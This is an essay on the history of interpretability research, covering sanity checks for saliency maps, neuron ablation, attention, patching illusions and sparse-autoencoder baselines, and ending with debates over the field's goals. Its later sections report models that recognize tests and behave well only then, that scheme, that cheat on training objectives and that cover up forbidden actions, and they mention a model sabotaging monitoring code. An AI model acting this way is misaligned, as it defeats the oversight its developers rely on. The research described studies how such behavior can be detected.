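TCAV's users had to show that their concept did better than a random one, a check that many later steering studies omitted. Two vision papers from 2018 showed what can go wrong without such checks. One found that some popular saliency maps look nearly the same whether the network is trained or has randomized weights. The other found that neurons that respond mainly to one class matter no more to a network's overall accuracy than other neurons do. Language researchers ran into versions of both problems between 2019 and 2026, though only some of them appear to have known about the vision work.

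### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map should show which pixels mattered to a classifier, so it should change if the classifier loses everything it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including Been Kim of TCAV, tested whether it does. The tests used Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

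"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran two tests. The first replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, one block at a time, starting from the output. Inception v3 took 17 steps. After each step, the test compared the new saliency map with the original, partly by rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the pixels' order of importance. The second test trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. A network can do this only by memorizing, and it can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

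| Method | How it makes the map | After randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly | Changed |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighted by each channel's effect on the class score | Changed |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
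| Integrated Gradients | Similar, with the gradient averaged over fainter versions of the picture | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Barely changed with random weights |
| Guided GradCAM | The product of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM | Barely changed with random weights |

With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would look convincing to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

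The two methods with mixed results show that visual inspection can mislead. A bird remained recognizable in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, although the rank correlation (with signs included) between this map and the original had fallen to zero almost at once. A handwritten digit on a black background shows why. The background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero. Even random numbers multiplied by the picture produce something shaped like the digit.

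Adebayo's team also analyzed a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region of the picture, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. It changes where there is an edge. An untrained network can therefore produce a map that resembles the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. The edges often coincide with the object, and a person who expects the map to explain the network's output will tend to read it that way.

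Failing the test is a reason to reject a method, at least for tasks such as debugging that depend on what the model learned, but passing it proves little. Even a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the pictures. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a map from a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. This weakens the original verdict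 on Guided Backpropagation, but the revised test still compares maps with those from a random network. Vision researchers still run the original test on new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized.

### Removing the most selective neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

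(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_other is its average on all the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike and 1 for a neuron that fires for only one.

They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test pictures. In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A larger network trained on ImageNet also showed no evidence that selective neurons mattered more. Removing neurons harmed networks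 that had memorized shuffled labels more than networks that had learned real patterns.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or generating images that excite them, might be misleading. That would have undercut much of the Distill group's work, but Morcos and colleagues added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. The difference is large, because a neuron that detects fur and fires equally for CIFAR-10's cats, deer, dogs and horses, and for nothing else, would have a class selectivity of only 0.5, even though it has one clear meaning.

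Torralba's group at MIT replied within months. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing a neuron that responds to beds from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the neurons in the same layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%. The more selective the neuron was, the larger the drop in its worst-hit class.

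The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, because each class had only 200 test pictures. Comparing with random directions guards against this, and removing a neuron harmed the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found uneven damage in another network, VGG-19, where removing up to a quarter of a layer's filters harmed some classes far more than others and improved a few.

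Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that removing neurons one at a time can hide a neuron's importance, because another neuron may do the same job. They also argued that removal can show whether a trained network uses a neuron, but not whether the network had to learn it. To address this, they trained networks with an added penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse, so looking for it in single neurons "may be a red herring".

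This is consistent with the MIT result, because a network can rely on its bed neuron even though another network, trained differently, would manage without one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity is nevertheless important during the first rounds of training. It also notes that Leavitt and Morcos later found that increasing selectivity protected networks against adversarial attacks, while reducing it protected them against natural distortions.

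The two lines of work yield three rules:

1. Compare an explanation with what the same method produces for a random network.
2. Test whether a part matters by intervening on it, and look for damage in the cases where it should matter as well as on average.
3. State an explanation precisely enough that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The study of curve detectors followed the third rule, since each of its seven arguments could have failed. Research on language models has often encountered the problem behind the second rule. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 show the redundancy that Leavitt and Morcos described. Averages remain a problem too. Goodfire's finding that a model performs almost as well without its weakest neuron activations is an average over text. That average would barely change if the model became far worse at a few rare subjects, as the scene classifier did with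 youth hostels.

### Attention as an explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested by intervention whether attention weights explain a language model's predictions. The weights had seemed to be a ready-made saliency map because they show how much the model takes from each word. For each input to a trained model, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They found very different weights for a significant number of inputs, which makes it hard to call either set the reason for the prediction in those cases.

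This can happen because attention mixes vectors from different positions. If those vectors are nearly the same, any attention weights give nearly the same mixture. This similarity is quite possible when earlier layers have already spread information across the sentence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They pointed out that the search treated each input separately, so it did not show that any single model would attend in those ways. They instead trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words. They also proposed feeding the attention weights into a much simpler network to check whether the weights are informative outside the model that produced them.

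Later results depended on the task and the model. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the second kind of adversary for text classification, but could not get it to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) changed the models to make them depend more on attention. On one dataset, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered an ordinary model's score by 9.8 points. The same change lowered the score of a model also trained to predict hidden words by 76.3 points, so attention clearly affected that model's answers.

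Jain and Wallace's paper came out only four months after Adebayo's, so language researchers had little time to forget the vision lesson. They reached the second rule at about the same time as vision researchers. The mechanistic work that followed also avoided treating attention weights as a full explanation. Elhage's team separated where a head attends from what it copies, and researchers tested induction heads by removing them. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still finds it necessary to describe attention maps as a partial explanation that does not show whether the information was necessary for the prediction.

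### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Interventions can also mislead. By 2023, researchers were using gradient descent to search a layer for a single direction whose value, when copied from one run of a model into another, changed the answer as they wanted. They took a successful search as evidence that the model stores the relevant information along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can succeed even where the model stores no useful information.

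Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no effect on it and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so the neurons are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the value from a run with input 3 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The two runs differ by √2 along this direction, because the first neuron differs by 2. Adding √2 times the direction gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if the input were 3. But the third neuron, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The patch changed the output by activating the second neuron, which is normally 0, based on a difference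 in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output.

A transformer's MLP layers have many dimensions where this could happen. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. The team looked for the illusion in the task where GPT-2 completes a sentence about Mary and John. They copied activations between prompts with the names in opposite order and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong name.

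| What the team copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, while copying one direction within it seemed to produce nearly half the effect needed to reverse the answer. Most of that effect vanished when the team removed the part of the direction that has no influence by itself. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and other evidence about the circuit had already pointed to that location. The two extra tests are easy to run, and together they expose an illusion that a single successful patch does not reveal.

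Makelov and colleagues also showed that copying along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like ROME's. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may explain the mismatch that Hase's team found between tracing and editing.

Whether a pathway counts as real or silent depends partly on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes in the small example can make the misleading direction the one that carries the input. They answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had used the search method in question, replied in 2024 that even explanations most researchers would accept can count as illusions under this definition. The reply makes the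 label less useful, but a researcher who finds that intervening on a direction works, while intervening on its whole layer does not, still has to explain the difference.

Makelov's team knew the lesson from vision research and applied it. They cite Adebayo's paper and the study of example lists in BERT as earlier interpretability illusions.

### Features from an untrained transformer

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo's test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) almost unchanged, and cited it as the template for their own. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had new random weights with the same overall magnitude as the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings. Others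 had the models' weights from before training. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and tried to identify, using only the descriptions, which marked tokens had activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped across the layers, so a researcher could not have told from the scores alone which network had learned anything. The noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random transformers scored lower than the trained ones.

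An untrained transformer gives a word the same starting vector every time it appears, and random layers scramble this vector without destroying the information in it. So an SAE can find a feature that fires on the word "Paris", a language model can label it correctly, and the label will predict well when the feature fires. This structure comes from the text rather than from training, much as the digit visible in a map made of random gradients came from the input image.

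Heap's team found that one measure did separate trained networks from random ones: how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract, whereas features from random models kept responding to one or a few tokens. The team therefore claims only that a high average interpretability score isn't evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

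Some language researchers had used this control from the start. In 2023 Bricken's team compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that their interpretability scores differed. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained transformers than from random ones. Hewitt and Liang had added a random baseline to probing in 2019, and the BERT team compared single units with random directions in 2021.

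SAE researchers knew to test against random baselines but mostly did not do so. The early results were reassuring, which may be why the test did not become standard as researchers moved to larger models, where Heap's results suggest it was most needed. Heap and colleagues were still asking for routine random baselines in 2025.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions that rebuild the activations were random and fixed, and only the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the encoder's weights, which largely determine what each feature responds to, were random and fixed. A third let the directions from the first version change during training but kept each close to its random starting point.

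The table shows results for one type of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. The second column is the share of variance the SAE reconstructs. The third is the accuracy of detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature (guessing gives 0.5). The last is a combined score for changing one fact about a subject and leaving its other facts unchanged.

| SAE | Reconstruction | Recognizing a concept | Changing a fact |
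|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the version with directions near random ones. This is partly because, among 73,728 features, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

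Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their summary takes the best baseline for each score, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at recognizing concepts in 21, and at changing facts in 20.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its start. A random vector in this 2,304-dimensional space typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, so the SAE had room to learn a great deal. A limit of 0.95 is a better test because it allows a similarity of only 0.31. Under that limit,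 the score for recognizing concepts fell to 0.637 and the score for changing facts fell to 0.681, both still uncomfortably close to the trained SAE's scores.

A test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the researchers knew which features the SAEs should find. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct settings. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. This shows that a good solution existed in the simpler case, and the reconstruction score was little help in identifying which SAEs had missed it. Unlike these artificial features, real ones are probably not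 independent of each other, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

The title repeats Adebayo's, but the paper does not cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It does cite Heap's study, which cites Adebayo's, so the idea may have come indirectly. The team also applied its test to vision, comparing trained and random SAEs on CLIP. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but in the other two, many were just as ambiguous.

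Comparisons with random baselines have become more common in other recent work, including *Metonymic Circuits* and Goodfire's study of neurons. The compute required does little to explain why SAE researchers took so long to make them, since each of Korznikov's SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.

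## The people, the institutions and the goal of full reverse-engineering

Vision researchers brought their tools to language models, but often without the warnings about those tools. That may have something to do with who moved and where they published. Olah's group started again at a new company and published on its own website, while Bau worked with language researchers who already had their own literature. Many people who joined later came from outside both fields, and they took on the Circuits team's most ambitious goal, to understand a whole network part by part.

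### Where the vision researchers went

Olah worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, where his group was called Clarity. Dario Amodei recalls that Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the new company's direction and focused it on language models. Olah already had allies there. In 2020 he and his colleagues thanked Amodei, Tom Brown and Amanda Askell in *Zoom In*, and in 2022 all three co-wrote *Softmax Linear Units*, an Anthropic paper on neurons in language models.

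| Researcher | Vision work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Feature visualization and circuits, at Google and OpenAI | Language models at Anthropic, from 2021 |
| Shan Carter | Activation atlases and circuits | Sparse autoencoders at Anthropic (2023) |
| Gabriel Goh | Circuits and CLIP's neurons, at OpenAI | Sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, still at OpenAI (2024) |
| Nick Cammarata | Curve detectors, at OpenAI | GPT-4's explanations of neurons (2023), then Goodfire |
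| David Bau | Network Dissection and image generators, at MIT | Editing facts in GPT (2022), then Northeastern University |
| Been Kim | TCAV and tests of saliency maps, at Google | Co-author of Hase's study of fact editing (2023) |
| Martin Wattenberg | TCAV, at Google | The interpretability illusion in BERT (2021), then Harvard |
| Ari Morcos | Class-selective neurons, at DeepMind | Co-founded DatologyAI, which selects training data |

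Most of these people continued to work on interpretability but studied a different kind of network. Morcos left the field, as did Alexander Mordvintsev, whose experiments had started Google's line of work. Mordvintsev turned to neural cellular automata, which are grids of simple units that grow a picture by reacting to their neighbors. Tom McGrath, who discussed the philosophy of science with Olah's team while at DeepMind, later co-founded Goodfire.

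At Northeastern, Bau has led the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs large open models and lets outside researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. The largest open language models need hardware that few universities own. Vision researchers had less need of such a service because InceptionV1 fits on an ordinary computer.

By 2025 the field had grown far beyond the people who founded it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities, and organizations such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI. Bau and Wattenberg were among the few contributors who had also worked on the vision papers.

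### Distill and what replaced it

Distill suited the Circuits team's evidence. The case for a curve detector depends partly on looking at many images, and an interactive article lets readers browse them instead of trusting a handful of examples. The Circuits thread also gave critics a place to respond. It combined short invited articles with commentary, and readers could join the discussion in a channel on Distill's Slack.

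Some of the most useful criticism came from neuroscientists. In 2019 Brian Wandell, who studies human vision, pressed the team about not using tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus changes. He also stressed that neurons come in families. The team credited him with making its work much stronger, and its rotation test on the ten curve detectors follows both pieces of advice. The team also thanked the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen, whose sparse dictionaries became a model for language researchers three years later.

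Distill went on hiatus in July 2021, three months after the Circuits thread ended. Its volunteer editors cited burnout. In December, Anthropic began its Transformer Circuits Thread, which kept the interactive style and much of the earlier thread's name. Anthropic published the new thread on its own website, whereas Distill had been a journal with outside reviewers.

Other mechanistic researchers rarely used journals either. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they mostly shared their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers could get criticism quickly on forums, and several of the best objections in this field first appeared as comments. But nobody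 there was responsible, as a reviewer would be, for checking which earlier work an article had missed.

### Interpretability as a natural science

*Zoom In* begins with the microscope, which, by Olah's team's account, languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The team used this example to answer a worry among interpretability researchers that their work was too qualitative to count as science, since the discovery of cells had also been qualitative.

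The essay also draws on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, which defines what to study, how to study it and what counts as a good result. Without one, they struggle to be productive. McGrath pointed out to the team how closely interpretability resembled a field that does not yet have a paradigm.

This view affected what the team thought of benchmarks. Researchers with a deep learning background wanted a standard test for scoring interpretability methods, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful. Olah's team preferred to make claims about a particular network, as a biologist does about an organism, and to check whether those claims were true. Since it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, the team concentrated on tiny circuits,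 where an experiment can refute a claim.

Problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give this position some support, since neither reconstruction scores nor automatic interpretability scores reliably showed whether a dictionary had captured what a network learned. The comparison with Hooke is less convincing, because it selects a descriptive project that succeeded. Phrenologists also made detailed maps, but they chose the wrong units, bumps on the skull. In late 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether the right units for describing a network are neurons, SAE features or something else.

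Kuhn's work can also support using the benchmarks that Olah's team distrusted. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader quoted him as writing that paradigms win by solving a few problems practitioners consider acute. On that reading, a field without a paradigm should look for practical problems to solve, and benchmarks could help it find a paradigm.

### Two communities studying the same models

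Other researchers were already interpreting language models when the Circuits researchers began to study them. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community in natural language processing (NLP) that was publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016. The community held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. These researchers studied attention, trained probes, looked for neurons that track sentiment or syntax, and often checked their findings with interventions.

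A vision researcher could easily have missed all this. In 2020 most people in machine learning treated images as the standard case and language as an application. Saphra found that among that year's papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. The circuits approach was new in vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued work already under way, and that the newcomers did not engage with the people doing it.

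They support this with several cases of repeated work. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig's and Geiger's teams had used it on language models two years earlier. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, which relies on patching. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. SAE researchers were still learning a similar lesson in 2025. Even gradient-based saliency returned as a mechanistic tool, although Olah had coined "mechanistic" to set his work apart from it.

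NLP researchers complained about this in public. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that *Representation Engineering*, by Zou and colleagues, failed to engage with about five years of work on the same topics. The paper did cite forerunners from vision, including TCAV and Network Dissection, so it had not neglected earlier work in general. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A year later he suggested that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability was mainly the authors' social network.

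Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and many of the complaints they quote are social media posts, which are not a fair sample of opinion. They sort papers into the two camps partly by the lead authors' background and contacts, so some social separation between the camps is true by definition. The technical precedents don't depend on that sorting, and readers can check their dates.

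Their history fits the Distill group better than the MIT group. The vision researchers who lost touch with earlier language work were mainly those in the Distill group, who had set up their own place to publish. At MIT, Bau worked with the existing language community from early in his move into language, as Belinkov co-authored both Vig's study of gender bias and ROME. Andreas had also worked with Bau and Torralba on describing neurons in vision models.

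Earlier studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behavior, whereas the newcomers' work on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers cooperate. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited NLP researchers. The newcomers were also particularly interested in polysemantic neurons, and they more often used interventions to confirm their interpretations of attention patterns. They also brought money and people. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions in grants, and from 2021 a program called MATS trained researchers who had no background in machine learning. By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for that word.

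The mechanistic side's replies mostly concerned culture. In his guide, Nanda acknowledged that the boundary was hard to define but said the field "feels distinct" in its research taste and standards of evidence. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to specialized language conferences. The language conferences' restrictions on posting drafts online had discouraged them, and the organizers have since dropped those rules. The neglect was mutual, since many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic researchers' forums existed. Mechanistic researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence for a lack of interest.

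### The case for an MRI

Many newcomers came because they thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and that understanding it would help. For them, the long-term goal mattered more than any single finding. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* described how the company expected to reach that goal, first by resolving superposition and then by taking on the other challenges, above all scaling its methods to large models.

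Amodei made the best-known public case for the program in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described AI models as grown rather than built, so their makers can't say why a model chose one word over another. A model that had learned to deceive people would presumably behave well under observation, so its behavior is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. Amodei compared relying on such evidence to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

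He therefore wanted a checkup, something like an MRI scan, that would be highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and other flaws. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems and scan it again. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic secretly gave a model a flaw, and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

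Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He was less sure the world had that long, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also asked other companies to invest more in interpretability. He asked governments to restrict chip exports to China, which he hoped would buy time, and to require developers to disclose their safety practices.

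Amodei's essay shifts between two goals, one much harder than the other. The harder goal is to understand all of a model's pieces, which Amodei admitted was far off. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, far more than Anthropic's sparse autoencoders had found. The easier goal is to detect most serious problems. This may be possible without full understanding, just as a doctor can find a tumor on an MRI without knowing what each neuron in the brain does.

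### DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's first transformer circuits paper, and Josh Engels, who had found the circle of weekdays, wrote the announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with colleagues. They wanted to solve problems that stand between today's AI and a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

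Their favorite example came from Anthropic's usual safety tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing when it was in a test, and it behaved well when it did. A team under Jack Lindsey computed a steering vector from two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The misaligned behavior returned at a rate of about 8%. SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple subtraction.

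The case is a good argument that partial understanding can be useful, but it is a weaker measurement of Claude's true behavior, because a steering vector can also change behavior through side effects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* names this as a core difficulty of such work.

The team changed course for two reasons. First, models had become more interesting to study because they now showed signs of scheming, cheating on their training objectives and recognizing tests. Researchers no longer had to guess what future problems might look like. Second, the team was disappointed with the ambitious program. SAEs still left large reconstruction errors, other parts of a model compensated when researchers removed one, and most techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act as agents.

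Its remedy was to tie each project to a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks a larger goal. If the goal was to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the task might be to suppress test awareness in a current model. It recommended that researchers begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and try something elaborate only if those failed. They could still follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks, before looking for a task that would confirm they had found something.

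In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told an audience more bluntly that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for the Sonnet problem. He also thought that if a developer caught a model putting a security hole in monitoring code, interpretability researchers would be well placed to establish whether the model was confused or acting deliberately, and to make a case that others would accept.

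The change of direction was less of a break with *Zoom In* than it appears. The DeepMind team counts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, and Olah also used falsifiability as his standard for circuits. The two sides disagree about which predictions are worth the effort. For example, a claim about ten curve detectors can be true and thoroughly tested without helping anyone decide whether a model is safe.

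Others had made the same move earlier. A year before DeepMind's announcement, Tan (2024) wrote in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that he cared about a model's goals and beliefs, and that work on small mechanisms interested him only if it would help explain those goals and beliefs.

Some readers thought DeepMind's self-criticism had not gone far enough. One longtime skeptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems, called the outcome foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. The comment gives no evidence for that explanation, but Saphra and Wiegreffe offer some support for a milder version. They observe that topics Anthropic takes up often become the whole community's focus, as SAEs did after 2023.

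Another commenter objected to the reasoning behind the change, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that a rule requiring useful results within ten years would have steered them to other work. Defenders of the pragmatic approach answered that most progress comes from small improvements. These observations may both be true. Science needs some people who ignore practical uses, but it is still unclear how many of the few hundred people working on a possibly urgent problem should do so.

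*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint, about how measurement affects a field. It argues that researchers who work with a model's internals take on an extra burden and then have to compete with methods that ignore the internals. The work that survives is whatever wins that competition, whether or not it produced any understanding.

### Those who still want the whole machine

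The main reply to DeepMind, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), came within days. This personal essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, which can easily mislead the programmer. Full understanding would be like a proper debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once.

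The essay also argues that understanding is more likely to remain useful, because future AI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. A commenter added that using a simple signal to correct a model also creates pressure to hide that signal, so pragmatic methods may stop working when they are most needed.

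As evidence of progress, the essay compares two circuits. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John uses 1,664 attention channels, 64 in each of its heads. A circuit in a weight-sparse transformer does a similarly complicated task with roughly six channels and neurons. It also passes a somewhat stricter test, which fixes the rest of the network at its average over all kinds of text instead of over similar sentences. The essay acknowledges that its circuits come from specially trained models, which tilts the comparison in the new method's favor, but predicts that researchers can extend the approach to existing models.

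DeepMind's team had worried about research without feedback. The essay answers that ambitious work gets plenty of feedback, since every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a test that every method fails can't show which method is better. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and the essay admits that few people want to write a paper with stricter standards and less impressive results. As a modest next step, it proposes a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

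In a reply, one skeptic asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model from memory, the goal is out of reach, because the model contains more detail than a person can remember. Unlimited time for each question does not help enough, since a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. If a good but fallible explanation is enough, the ambitious program starts to resemble the pragmatic one. The skeptic still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Much of this dispute is therefore about how to describe the goal, though the choice affects which experiments people run first.

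The larger goal also has support from the language side. In *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, Christopher Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists have not given up, and he thinks "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists." This argument has a gap, because models are, as Amodei remarked, grown and not built. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, which biologists can't, but nobody designed the algorithm researchers are looking for.

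Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* sets a goal between the two positions. The company wants to trace problems in a model to their causes and fix them with precise edits, as software engineers do. This requires more than finding a steering vector that happens to work, but fixing one fault doesn't require explaining the rest of the model.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar change. The team had long focused mainly on taking models apart into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved toward research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study how models think at other levels of abstraction.

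Lindsey's first reasons are about demand for the team's help. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its output may not show that.

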